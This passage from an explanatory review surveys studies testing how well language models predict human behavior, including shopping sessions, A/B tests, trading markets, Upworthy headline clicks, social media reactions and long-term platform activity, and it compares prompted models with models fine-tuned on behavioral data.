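Knowing what people usually do can help predict even a hypothetical choice. In *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling*, Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked 92 students how they would commute in five kinds of weather. The best model given only text and no examples predicted 69.9% of their choices, about the same as a statistical model fitted to the survey (69.6%). Information about how a student normally travelled improved the predictions more consistently than anything else the researchers tried.

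Neither Moon and colleagues nor Ahmadi and colleagues compared the predictions with behavior. The noodle study has no sales data, and nobody recorded whether the students who said they would cycle in the rain did so.

### The next action in a real shopping session

Online shops record what their customers do, including on the many visits that end without a purchase. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 31,865 visits to Amazon by 3,526 people who had agreed to the data collection. At each step, a model received the text and structure of the current page and everything the shopper had done so far, and had to predict the next action, which could be a click, a search or closing the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, down to the product clicked or the words typed.

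The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.9% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on other sessions from the same dataset. They added Claude-written explanations of each action, since the logs don't record what shoppers were thinking. The fine-tuned model was right 17.3% of the time with the explanations and 16.7% without them.

These figures are low partly because the test is strict. Shoppers make typos and click on things for no reason, and the models couldn't see the product photos. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the models predicted whether each visit would end in a purchase. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20%, and the fine-tuned Qwen scored 34%.

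Only 14% of the visits ended in a purchase. If that was also true of the test sessions, a rule that predicted a purchase every time, using no information about the shopper, would have an F1 of about 24%, higher than any of the prompted models achieved.

The prompted models bought too often and kept shopping when people would have closed the window. They also relied on filters, while people searched repeatedly, an average of 2.8 times per visit. One shopper searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". The fine-tuned model predicted the second search, but Claude clicked on a gift card instead. Lu and colleagues suspect that this happens because developers train and test models on completing tasks, and a shopping task normally ends with a purchase. If they are right, improving a model as a shopping assistant could make it less accurate at predicting what shoppers do.

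On a second dataset, with 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 21% of actions and a fine-tuned Qwen 35%. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But in both datasets, a small model trained on behavioral data outperformed much larger prompted models.

### Simulating a test of two web pages

Most companies want to know which of two versions of a page works better and don't need to predict every click. They normally compare the versions with an A/B test, a field experiment that shows each visitor one version at random. A test takes weeks and exposes customers to pages that may be worse, so a simulation that could rule out bad ideas in advance would save money.

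*PAARS* (Mansour, Perelli and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare simulated shoppers with actual sales. It ran them through three past A/B tests of changes such as a new ranking of search results. The simulation correctly predicted whether sales would rise or fall in two of the three tests, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. The predicted changes were 10 to 30 times too large. The researchers suspect that the way they assigned goals to the simulated shoppers made the shoppers too likely to buy.

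Larger studies have mostly looked at clicks. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) built 935 simulated customers from anonymized records of an online shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred details such as age and income from each customer's record, then wrote a description of how the customer thinks about prices, brands and reviews. The researchers added statistics from the record, including how often the customer buys and how often viewing a product leads to a purchase. The model then played each customer, looked at screenshots of both versions in an A/B test in random order, and rated each version from 1 to 10. The version with the higher average rating was the predicted winner.

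The researchers tried this on 20 tests that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions. The table shows how often the model predicted the right direction, depending on what information it had about the customers.

| Information about the customers | Clicks | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 65% |
| One generic shopper | 40% | 60% |
| Demographic facts | 65% | 30% |
| Full profiles from the shop's records | 75% | 80% |
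| Full profiles from public purchase records | 70% | 90% |

Profiles based on behavior seem to help, but the margins of error are wide because with 20 tests, each one changes the score by 5 percentage points. The 75% and 80% also come from the best of four ways of asking the question, which the researchers chose using the same 40 tests. When the model rated each version without seeing the other, it was right only 40 to 45% of the time. Claude Opus got 60% of the 40 tests right with the chosen way of asking and 75% with a yes-or-no question.

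Benomar and colleagues had also removed tests whose real results were unclear, leaving 40 of more than 90. That makes sense for checking a method, because nobody can score a prediction against an unknown answer. But a company can't remove unclear tests in advance, and the small effects that make a test unclear are common.

### What guessing would score

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, included such tests. They simulated 67 comparisons of marketing images, texts and layouts, with 1,000 simulated customers in each. Each simulated customer had the behavioral profile of a real customer from the original test but, unlike the real one, could see both versions. This removes the random differences between the two groups. The simulation predicted the right direction 70% of the time.

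A coin flip would score 50%. The new version did better in 57% of the comparisons, so a rule that always predicts an improvement would score 57%. The best achievable score is well below 100% because the real tests are noisy. Hut and Masoero estimate that if the company ran the same test twice, the two results would agree on which version did better only 69% of the time.

A forecast can beat 69% if it contains more information than another run of the test would. If each test has an 81% chance of showing the true direction, two tests agree 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²), while a forecaster who knew every true direction would match the recorded results 81% of the time. A sensible guess scores 57%, so a score of 70% is roughly halfway between a sensible guess and perfect knowledge of the true directions.

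Hut and Masoero seem slightly too cautious in not treating the 70% as clear evidence that their simulation contains information about individual tests. They hold back partly because the simulation leans toward predicting improvements. But a simulation with only that lean would be expected to get at most 57% right, or about 38 of the 67 tests, and theirs got about 47. If the tests were independent, chance would produce a lead that large only about one time in fifty. The evidence is still suggestive at best, because the score was 65% when each simulated customer saw only one version.

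The simulation was much less reliable for deciding what to do. When Hut and Masoero sorted the results into launch, don't launch and inconclusive, the simulation matched the real tests 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It predicted effects several times too large, so its results nearly always looked conclusive. The researchers reduced this error by simulating the period before each test, when they knew how customers had behaved, and fitting a correction. On 16 tests, the correction cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, making a typical error about nine times smaller. But the real effects were small, so a forecast of no effect might have done nearly as well. More accurate effect sizes also don't help a company choose between two pages if the predicted direction is wrong.

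Squoosh AI, a company that sells such simulations, reports a far higher score in *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026). The company fine-tuned a model on human browsing data and evaluated it on 318 past A/B tests. The model had to predict whether the original page won, the new page won, or the test was inconclusive. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the best general-purpose model. The new page won in 43% of the tests, so always giving the most common answer would score between 43% and 57%.

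These results would be very useful if they held up for new tests. The company's model favored the new page in 126 tests, and the new page won 118 of them. A customer who ran only those 126 tests would have missed 19 of the 137 winning pages. Apart from the company's commercial interest, the main worry is that a winning page usually stays online after its test, so a model trained on later browsing data could have learned which version survived. The company could rule this out by publishing predictions before tests begin, which would be easy with hundreds of customers running tests.

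### Markets with simulated traders

In all these cases, each person's choice is separate. But in a market, every purchase affects the price the next buyer sees, so small errors in predicting individuals can accumulate.

Economists study this with laboratory markets in which they know what an asset is worth. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), each trader started with some cash and four shares. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of $0.70 (the experiment used its own currency, written here as dollars) and cash earned 5% interest. The researchers bought back every share for $14 at the end. Since $14 in cash also earns $0.70 per round, a share was worth $14 throughout, and traders had the information to work this out.

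Human traders often pay much more than $14, hoping to sell at an even higher price. Eventually the price crashes. In 19 human markets, the average price typically differed from $14 by about $21. Henning and colleagues ran the same market with 20 copies of a language model as the traders. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price was typically off by less than $1. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced bubbles, but the price was typically off by only $4 to $5. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price stayed well below $14 for a while, which didn't happen to the same extent in any human market. The researchers conclude that language models should not replace people in such experiments, even in a pilot study.

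That conclusion is right about these models, but others behave differently. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a market where six participants forecast the price and earn more for accurate forecasts. To set each round's price, the market takes the average forecast of the next round's price, adds 3, and divides the total by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. Forecasts are therefore almost self-fulfilling, and participants who expect the price to keep rising can push it up for a long time.

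In the original experiment, five of six human markets produced a bubble. Four of the models produced one in every run, and a fifth, Qwen3-32B, in 40% of runs. Seven produced none but made biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require a model capable enough to extrapolate a trend but not to calculate what the asset is worth. When they turned off reasoning in Qwen3-14B, which had produced a bubble in every run, the bubbles disappeared.

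Gemini 3 Flash could identify the experiment from its instructions and could state that people had produced bubbles in it. It still forecast exactly 60 in every round when it played against copies of itself. This is not very surprising, since the instructions told it to earn as much as possible, not to imitate a person. A model that can describe how people trade may not trade that way itself. Anyone using it to simulate human traders would at least have to ask it to imitate them, and then check whether it does.

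Simulated traders may also follow their own stated beliefs too closely. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a market much like the one Henning and colleagues studied, and some of its markets did produce bubbles. Like many human investors, the models sold winning shares too early and expected recent price changes to continue. But their forecasts were closely linked to their trades, whereas in surveys, real investors' expectations are only weakly related to what they hold. The simulated climate participants' actions were also closely linked to their beliefs. Some of the difference between the simulated traders and real investors is probably because each model wrote its forecast and its order in the same response, while a real investor may expect a crash and not get around to selling.

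Mixing models makes the outcome harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues put six models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, but about half of the mixed markets had a bubble, sometimes after a long calm period. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it stopped forecasting a price of 60 and began predicting what the others would do. It earned more than the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper.

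A researcher can therefore get a stable market or a bubble by choosing a different model, and needs data from human markets to know which choice is right. A model that matches human markets on one feature can still differ on others. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, and its bubbles peaked at a similar height. But they took about 7 rounds to form, compared with 16 for people, and after the peak the price took nearly 9 rounds to fall by half, compared with 3. A regulator who used this model to study how quickly to suspend trading in a crash would prepare for a much slower crash than people produce.

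## Predicting clicks, likes and watch time

Most visits to an online shop end without a purchase, so purchase data is scarce. Clicks, likes and minutes watched are plentiful, and platforms record them automatically. They are weaker evidence than a purchase, because a click takes only a few seconds and shows little more than that something caught the person's attention. But there are enough of them to train a model on what people did and then test it on thousands of cases left out of the training data.

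### The Upworthy headline tests

Between 2013 and 2015, the American website Upworthy ran an experiment on every article it published. Editors wrote several headlines for the same story, sometimes with different images, and the site showed each visitor one version at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 of these tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, covering 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks.

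*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives an example from a story about fracking. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 views, a click rate of 0.56%. A headline that presented Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to the drilling got 34 clicks from 2,734 views, or 1.24%. Both led to the same article, and readers saw one or the other at random, so the headline is the likely reason for the difference.

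Few records of behavior are this clean, but 22% of the archive's tests may be flawed. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, reported that from June 2013 to January 2014 the site was probably serving one version at a time instead of mixing them. They advise researchers to leave out the affected tests. The archive also contains no information about individual readers, so it can show whether a model predicts an audience's response, but not whether it predicts a particular person's.

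### Asking a model, or training it on clicks

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used the archive to compare two ways of getting a prediction from the same model. They left out the flawed period, trained on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on later ones. From each later test they took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, if both had the same image and opening paragraph. This gave 2,892 pairs. The model had to pick the headline with the higher click rate, so guessing would score 50%.

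They started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). When they asked it which of the two headlines it would click on in a social media feed, it picked the winner 53.7% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on the clicks from the earlier tests, it picked the winner 86.5% of the time.

For the fine-tuning, they showed the model the headlines from one test, labeled A, B, C and so on, and asked which one readers clicked the most. The model gives each letter a probability, p. The target for each headline is its share, q, which is its click rate divided by the sum of all the click rates in that test. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

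loss = −(q₁ ln p₁ + q₂ ln p₂ + q₃ ln p₃ + …)

The loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the shares. The fracking story had three headlines, with click rates of 0.56%, 0.72% and 1.24%, so their shares are 22%, 29% and 49%. A model that gives each headline a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. If its probabilities match the shares, the loss falls to 1.04, and if it then swaps the probabilities of the best and worst headlines, the loss rises to 1.26. Because the shares add up to 100% in every test, the model can lower its loss by learning what makes one headline get more clicks than another for the same story, but not by learning which stories attract more clicks.

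The table compares this model with others on the same 2,892 pairs.

| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, asked | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their results | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Word-count classifier trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
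| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

The jump from 53.7% to 86.5% overstates what a publisher would gain, because nobody would choose this version of Qwen3-8B, a base model trained to continue text but not to answer questions, as an adviser. Claude Opus 5.5 is a fairer comparison. It scored 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs when Jung and An let it reason at length and vote five times on each pair, which is still about 13 points lower. The 0.6B model's result is more striking, since that model is 13 times smaller than the 8B model and still beat every model that was only prompted.

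The base model seems to have had much of the necessary information before fine-tuning. Jung and An left its parameters unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of the headlines, and the classifier scored 81.3%. The model already distinguished headlines in ways that matter to readers, but it needed click data to learn whether each difference attracts readers or puts them off.

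The 8B model also needed a lot of training data. It scored 84.5% when trained on half of the roughly 7,500 sets of headlines, and 77.8% when trained on a quarter. A publisher with only a few hundred past tests might get no better predictions from training its own model than from asking a good commercial one.

Jung and An expected to improve on the formula above by fitting the raw numbers of viewings and clicks, the method they used for the 0.6B model. With the 8B model, this method scored 87.4%, but the difference from the formula's score could be due to chance. They had registered the comparison in advance and reported that their method did not beat the formula, which is somewhat reassuring, since both work at a company, Sigmine.

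Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a model could have seen the winners in its original training data and recognized them. Jung and An tested this by asking the base model to complete 600 headlines from the first half of each. It completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no more often than losers. They didn't run this check on Claude, but any recall would have raised its score and narrowed the gap.

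### Headlines that ask a question

Jung and An also looked at which headline features misled the models, and the clearest case was the question mark. Across the test pairs, the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.174. At most a quarter of the pairs had a question mark in just one headline, so this correlation means that the headline with the question mark lost at least two-thirds of the time in those pairs.

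When asked which headline it would click on, the 8B base model made choices that correlated with question marks at +0.075, so it picked the question in well over half of the pairs where only one headline was a question. Opus, asked to predict the click rate, leaned slightly against questions (−0.072), less than half as strongly as readers did. An 8B model fine-tuned on clicks and asked the same thing as the base model had a correlation of −0.165, almost the same as the readers.

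One pair of headlines shows the error, although Jung and An chose it because the base model and Opus both got it wrong. The headline "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click rate of 0.27%. The headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." had a rate of 1.20%. The base model and Opus picked the Batman headline, and the trained model picked the other.

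The base model still preferred question headlines when Jung and An asked which headline got the higher click rate, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the preference. They think that models, when asked, reproduce what people say they like. This is plausible, but they didn't survey readers to test it. Ye and colleagues asked people to pick the catchier of two Upworthy headlines whose click rates clearly differed, and the people did no better than guessing. So people's stated judgments also predict clicks poorly, but nobody has shown that people overrate question headlines as the models do.

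### Picking the best of several headlines

An editor usually has more than two headlines to choose from, and some will be about equally good. The 2,892 pairs leave out about a third of the later tests because those tests had no pair with a clear enough difference. Jung and An also tested the 8B model trained with the formula above on whole sets of about four headlines. It picked the top headline 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some of the misses are due to noise in the records, because which of two nearly equal headlines gets more clicks is a matter of chance.

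Ye and colleagues had found something similar with older models. On their test set, GPT-3.5 scored about the 33% they gave for random guessing, and GPT-4 scored 38 to 40%. A linear regression on sentence embeddings scored 46.3%, and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B scored 46.9%. Adding a few examples with the right answers to GPT-4's prompt raised its score by only 1 to 2 points, and examples with wrong answers did not do significantly worse. GPT-4 may have learned the format of the task from the examples rather than what readers like. In the later study, Jung and An raised Sonnet's score by 8 points with ten examples, but they picked examples similar to each new pair.

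Ye and colleagues concluded that a model should not replace live testing, and they designed an algorithm that combines the two. It treats the model's prediction as if it were earlier traffic. For example, a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 1,000 viewings with 10 clicks. If the next 1,000 real viewings bring 20 clicks, the estimate rises to 1.5% (30 out of 2,000). The prediction matters less as real traffic accumulates. The algorithm keeps sending readers to the headlines that look best, with some extra traffic for those whose estimates are still uncertain.

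They tested this by replaying the Upworthy data. With few readers, the combined method got 8 to 9% more clicks than running a standard A/B test and then showing the winner, and the model alone did about as well as the combined method. With more readers, the model alone fell behind because it had no way to correct its errors, and the combined method got 4 to 5% more clicks than either the model alone or the standard test. The combined method suits news well because a story may be stale before an ordinary test finishes.

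### Does it help to imagine the readers?

Many companies that sell audience simulations give the model a panel of invented people to play. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 190 Upworthy headline tests with a clear winner. In one version, the model played ten people with different demographic profiles and rated how likely each was to click. In the other, it played a generic reader. Each headline received 30 ratings in both versions.

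The generic reader did much better than the panel, picking the top headline 54.8% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with the panel's 39.1%. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 61.7% and 42.0%. Guessing was right about 30% of the time in a larger set of similar tests. Some of the 190 tests came from the archive's flawed period, and without them the generic reader's lead shrinks to 11 points for Gemini and grows to 22 for GPT-4.1. These scores are not comparable with Jung and An's 46.1%, because tests with a clear winner are easier.

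Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate responses to marketing text, so he had no obvious reason to want this result. But the result covers only one panel, and that panel did better than the generic reader at picking the most popular titles for images on Reddit. The Reddit comparison is weaker evidence, because he can't confirm that the two versions ran under the same conditions.

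He doesn't establish why the panel did worse. Asking a model to play a 45-year-old teacher may lead it to use information about teachers and neglect information about headlines. Jung and An's results fit this explanation, since all three models they tested both ways were less accurate when asked which headline the model would click than when asked which got more clicks. Profiles did seem to help in Benomar and colleagues' simulated A/B tests, but those profiles included customers' purchase records, which give a model much more information about behavior than a list of demographic facts does.

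Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, showed 56 invented social media posts to 1,511 Serbians and asked whether they would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each one. Then 27 language models took on a persona for each person and predicted that person's answers. The participants' answers are stated judgments, because nobody reacted to a real post on a real platform.

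The models correctly predicted whether a given reaction would happen 70.7% of the time. Always predicting no reaction would have scored about 79%, because most reactions are rare. The researchers therefore ran a second test that included only likes and dislikes. They scored it with a measure that works like a correlation and gives zero to any prediction that ignores the person and the post. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.30. A simple classifier that counted words in the post and the person's profile, giving more weight to unusual ones, scored 0.36.

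The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on some of the participants' reactions, while the language models had seen none. The classifier may just have learned which of the 56 posts most people liked. The result is still useful to anyone who has a few thousand recorded reactions, because the classifier is far cheaper to run. But someone with no data can't train a classifier and might reasonably settle for the language models' 0.30.

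Adding people's attitudes, habits and personality to their demographic profiles raised accuracy on the five reactions only from 69.6% to 71.5%, and made almost no difference on likes and dislikes.

### Likes, news and watch time

Training on behavior may work unusually well for headlines, since the text is most of what the reader sees. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found a similar advantage for likes on Twitter. Their benchmark, PersuasionBench, contains pairs of tweets that the same company posted within 45 days of each other, with similar content but very different numbers of likes. GPT-4o, with ten examples in its prompt, picked the more popular tweet 60 to 62% of the time. A 13B model they trained on like counts was right 77 to 81% of the time, including on companies it had never seen.

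These were not randomized tests, so one tweet may have received more likes because the platform showed it to more people. A model trained on such records can learn how the platform distributes tweets as well as what the audience likes. The Upworthy results agree with these, which makes it less likely that differences in exposure explain the whole advantage.

Singh and colleagues also examined how marketers at a large company divided more than $10 million among over 1,000 advertisements. The budgets had no significant correlation with how well the advertisements performed. The researchers take this as a sign that even experts can't predict what will persuade other people. But budgets are an imperfect measure of what marketers predict, since a company may spend heavily on a dull advertisement for a product it needs to sell.

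Jung and An extended their comparison to three more datasets. The first contained short videos, and the model had to predict whether a video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. The second contained lists of news articles, and the model had to predict which one a particular reader clicked. In the third, the model received the captions of two videos and had to predict which one a particular viewer watched to the end or for more than about 18 seconds. Jung and An trained a separate 8B model for each dataset and compared it with Claude Sonnet.

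| Behavior | Information given | Guessing | Claude, asked | 8B model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes per view | Title, category and description of the images | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
| News clicks | Headlines only | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| News clicks | Headlines and the reader's past clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time | Captions only | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Watch time | Captions, viewer's profile and past viewing | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

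The trained model had a clear advantage only for likes. On 200 new videos, it scored 78% with the image descriptions, and Claude scored 58%. With only the title and category, its lead on those videos was 9 points, which is too uncertain to confirm an advantage. Length alone predicted 68.6% of the original videos correctly, compared with 71.8% for the trained model using titles and categories, so some of the model's success may come from a very simple pattern.

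For news clicks, both models improved by about 9 points when they saw up to ten headlines that the reader had clicked before. The trained model's small lead then disappeared on 3,000 new lists, where it scored 38.1% and Claude scored 38.6%. Claude also had behavioral data in its prompt, so this result doesn't show that such data are useless for news. For predicting a reader's next click, the reader's own past clicks seem to matter more than training on thousands of other people's.

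A reader's history helped Claude only when the question was about that reader. The history made no difference when Jung and An asked which article had the highest click rate among all readers. This is consistent with Claude using the history to work out the reader's interests.

No method predicted watch time well. Whether someone keeps watching a video depends largely on what happens in it, and captions contain little of that information. Adding the viewer's history raised Claude's score by about 6 points but hardly changed the trained model's score, apparently because that model never learned to use the history. A better training method might fix that, so this result is only weak evidence against training on watch time in general.

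These results all come from particular platforms, and the strongest come from one publisher, Upworthy, whose readers mostly arrived through social media more than ten years ago. Readers' tastes seem to have been fairly stable within the archive. A simple classifier trained only on tests from before June 2013 lost about 3 points when predicting results from 2015, and more than half of that loss came from having less data. But Upworthy's style became so common that Facebook later reduced its reach, and today's readers may respond differently. A newspaper would have to train a model on its own tests, and nobody has shown that a model trained on Upworthy's tests would help it.

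### Three months of one person's activity

In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test whether models can follow a person's behavior over months. Their benchmark, OmniBehavior, uses records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where some of the team work. It covers 200 users over three months in late 2025, including the videos they watched, their searches, purchases and conversations with customer service. One user searched for the brand Xiaomi, came across it again in several parts of the app, and bought something during a live broadcast 12 days later, a sequence that a record of the final session alone would mostly have missed.

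For each of 6,000 cases, a model received the user's profile, past activity and current situation, and had to predict what the user did. The best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.6 out of 100 overall. Three people who could search the same records scored 56.1 on a sample of the cases. A higher score is possible, because the three were strangers to the users and had trouble finding the relevant details in the long histories. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may well have closed some of the gap.

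As with the news clicks, a person's own history helped. On yes-or-no actions such as liking or sharing, Qwen3-235B had an F1 score (the measure Lu and colleagues used for purchases) of 0.26 when given the user's own history, and 0.12 when given no history or another user's. But for users with very long records, giving the models up to 128,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of past activity didn't reliably improve predictions compared with shorter extracts.

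Chen, Xu and colleagues found three consistent differences between simulated and real users. One was that the simulated users were too active. Real users took actions such as liking or buying on fewer than 10% of occasions, and models such as Gemini 3 Flash overestimated their engagement by 40 to 60%. Simulated Amazon shoppers also bought too often and rarely gave up. This makes such simulations particularly unhelpful for predicting which customers are about to leave.

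The simulated users were also too alike. Among real users, two samples of one person's behavior typically differed only 0.29 times as much as the behavior of two different people. For simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87. A ratio of 1 would mean that two users differ no more than two samples from the same user, so the simulation had removed much of what makes users distinguishable.

Finally, the simulated customers were too positive. Real customers often wrote angry messages to customer service, while the simulated ones were more polite and stayed neutral or pleasant. The researchers blame the training that makes commercial models agreeable. The Serbian study fits only part of this pattern. Its simulated people were too active, ignoring 17% of posts when real people said they would ignore 30%. But they chose "dislike" for 36% of posts, compared with 20% for real people. Simulated people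 may be polite in conversation but disapprove too often when they choose from a list of reactions.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, studied the same question in a shared office rather than online. They filmed the office for 43 hours with 11 cameras and recorded when people were using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone or out of the room. They then used six methods to simulate the five people who were there most. Some methods gave the model a description of the person, one gave it examples of full days, and another gave it statistics on which activities tend to follow one another and how common each is at different times of day.

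The statistics brought the overall mix and order of activities closest to reality. But they also split the day into too many short episodes and made each person's days too alike. As with survey answers, a simulation could match the group and still get individuals wrong. The study covered only five people in one office for one week, so the methods could easily rank differently elsewhere.

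## What makes predictions of behavior better: size, prompting, fine-tuning and statistical correction

Many of the models studied so far were small or are now out of date, so some of their errors may disappear as models improve. The studies can't show whether that will happen, because most of them tested only a few models on a task specific to the study.

### Larger models

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, gave 45 models the same questions from 20 datasets, which include opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles and moral dilemmas. For each question, a model had to predict what share of a group chose each answer. The score uses the total variation distance, which is the share of people who would have to change their answers to turn one distribution into the other:

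score = 100 × (1 − distance from prediction to real answers / distance from even split to real answers)

Suppose 80% of shoppers say they would buy a water filter. An even split is 30 points away from that. A prediction of 70% is 10 points away and scores 67, while a prediction of 40% is 40 points away and scores −33. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because people sometimes do split evenly and nobody can divide by zero.)

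The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means that predicting an even split would have been more accurate than using their predictions. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but each further equal gain in score required multiplying the model's size again. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

On SimBench, the leading models did best on ordinary survey questions and worse on gambles and moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between predicting values and predicting actions, but they also describe the decision questions as asking what people would hypothetically do. People who answered a question about a runaway train, for example, did not face a real one. SimBench is therefore weak evidence about what people actually do.

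Models from different companies differ in many ways besides size, so Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 models with the same architecture (Qwen3) and the same source of training text. The computing power used in training varied by a factor of 100. Predictions improved steadily with computing power on both the World Values Survey, a global opinion survey, and Psych-101, the collection of experiments behind Centaur. Computing power alone accounted for 85% of the variation in the models' error on the survey and 97% on the experiments.

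The researchers then used 35 existing open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate how much further growth would improve predictions. In one experiment with slot machines, the best model predicted 72% of choices. The researchers estimate that about 40 times as much computing power would raise this to 90%, but they acknowledge that this is a long extrapolation.

They do not expect size alone to help with at least a third of the experiments. In one experiment, the payouts of different options were related, so players could generalize from one to another, and larger models predicted their choices no better than smaller ones. In seven others, including a study of risky choices, a model's error was only weakly related to its accuracy, so a lower error might not mean more correct predictions. People's attitudes to risk can also change from one session to the next, which limits how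 well any model could predict their choices.

Ziems and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would remove the obstacle by training models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101. In four of the five difficult experiments they examined, larger models did not do significantly better than smaller ones. Larger models did do better in two easier experiments, so a shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the result. Much larger models could still behave differently, and none of the tests included commercial reasoning models.

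Size also helps more in some countries than in others. Scores on general benchmarks accounted for 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadian opinion, but only 6% for Pakistani opinion. The link tended to be stronger for countries whose cities appear more often in web text.

Models may be slowest to improve at predicting how people change. Ziems and colleagues gave models an American's answers from surveys going back to 1986 and asked them to predict that person's answers in 2019. The best model was right 65% of the time. They estimate that raising this by 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power.

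### Training a model to be an assistant

Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant by training it to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where nearly everyone agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. As disagreement grew, the gain shrank, and eventually tuning lowered the score.

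They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. Tuning stopped helping at about 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to a split of roughly 76% to 24%, so tuning tended to hurt when the split was closer.

Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly adds about 6.5 points, probably because the model follows the instructions better, but subtracts about 1.7 points by making its predictions too concentrated. That concentration fits the narrow spread of simulated survey answers. Part of the difference between tuned and base models may come from the method, because the researchers asked tuned models to write out percentages but read the base models' probabilities directly. These methods can give different answers even for the same model, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often they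 differ on a group's most common opinion.

Models can also predict badly when most people do the same thing. Most real visits to Amazon ended without a purchase, but the simulated shoppers bought too often.

### Changing the prompt

Letting models reason before they answer did not consistently improve their predictions on SimBench. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1, and raised the scores of two other models slightly. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the predicted answers too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb.

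*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared model-written answers with 1.17 million answers from three online platforms and found a related error. When researchers asked models to write answers that would attract more engagement, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step arguments. Real engagement was more closely associated with emotional and expressive writing, and was slightly lower for answers with more explicit reasoning. The researchers' correction reduced the gap by an average of 54%, more than reasoning or imitation of examples did. But they could identify the error only because they had records of what real users engaged with.

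Adding personas or examples to the prompt can bring a model's answers closer to a group's opinions, but according to *Speak vs. Know*, earlier research shows that a gap remains. When Li and Ji included real examples in the prompt, the answers became more realistic, but most of the predictions of treatment effects got worse. No style of prompt has helped reliably across these studies, so researchers have to test each one on the outcome they want to predict.

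### Information that the answers leave out

A model's internal calculations can contain more information about people than its answers do. To look for this information, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, trained probes, small programs that learned to predict the distribution of a group's survey answers from the numbers inside the model as it processed a question.

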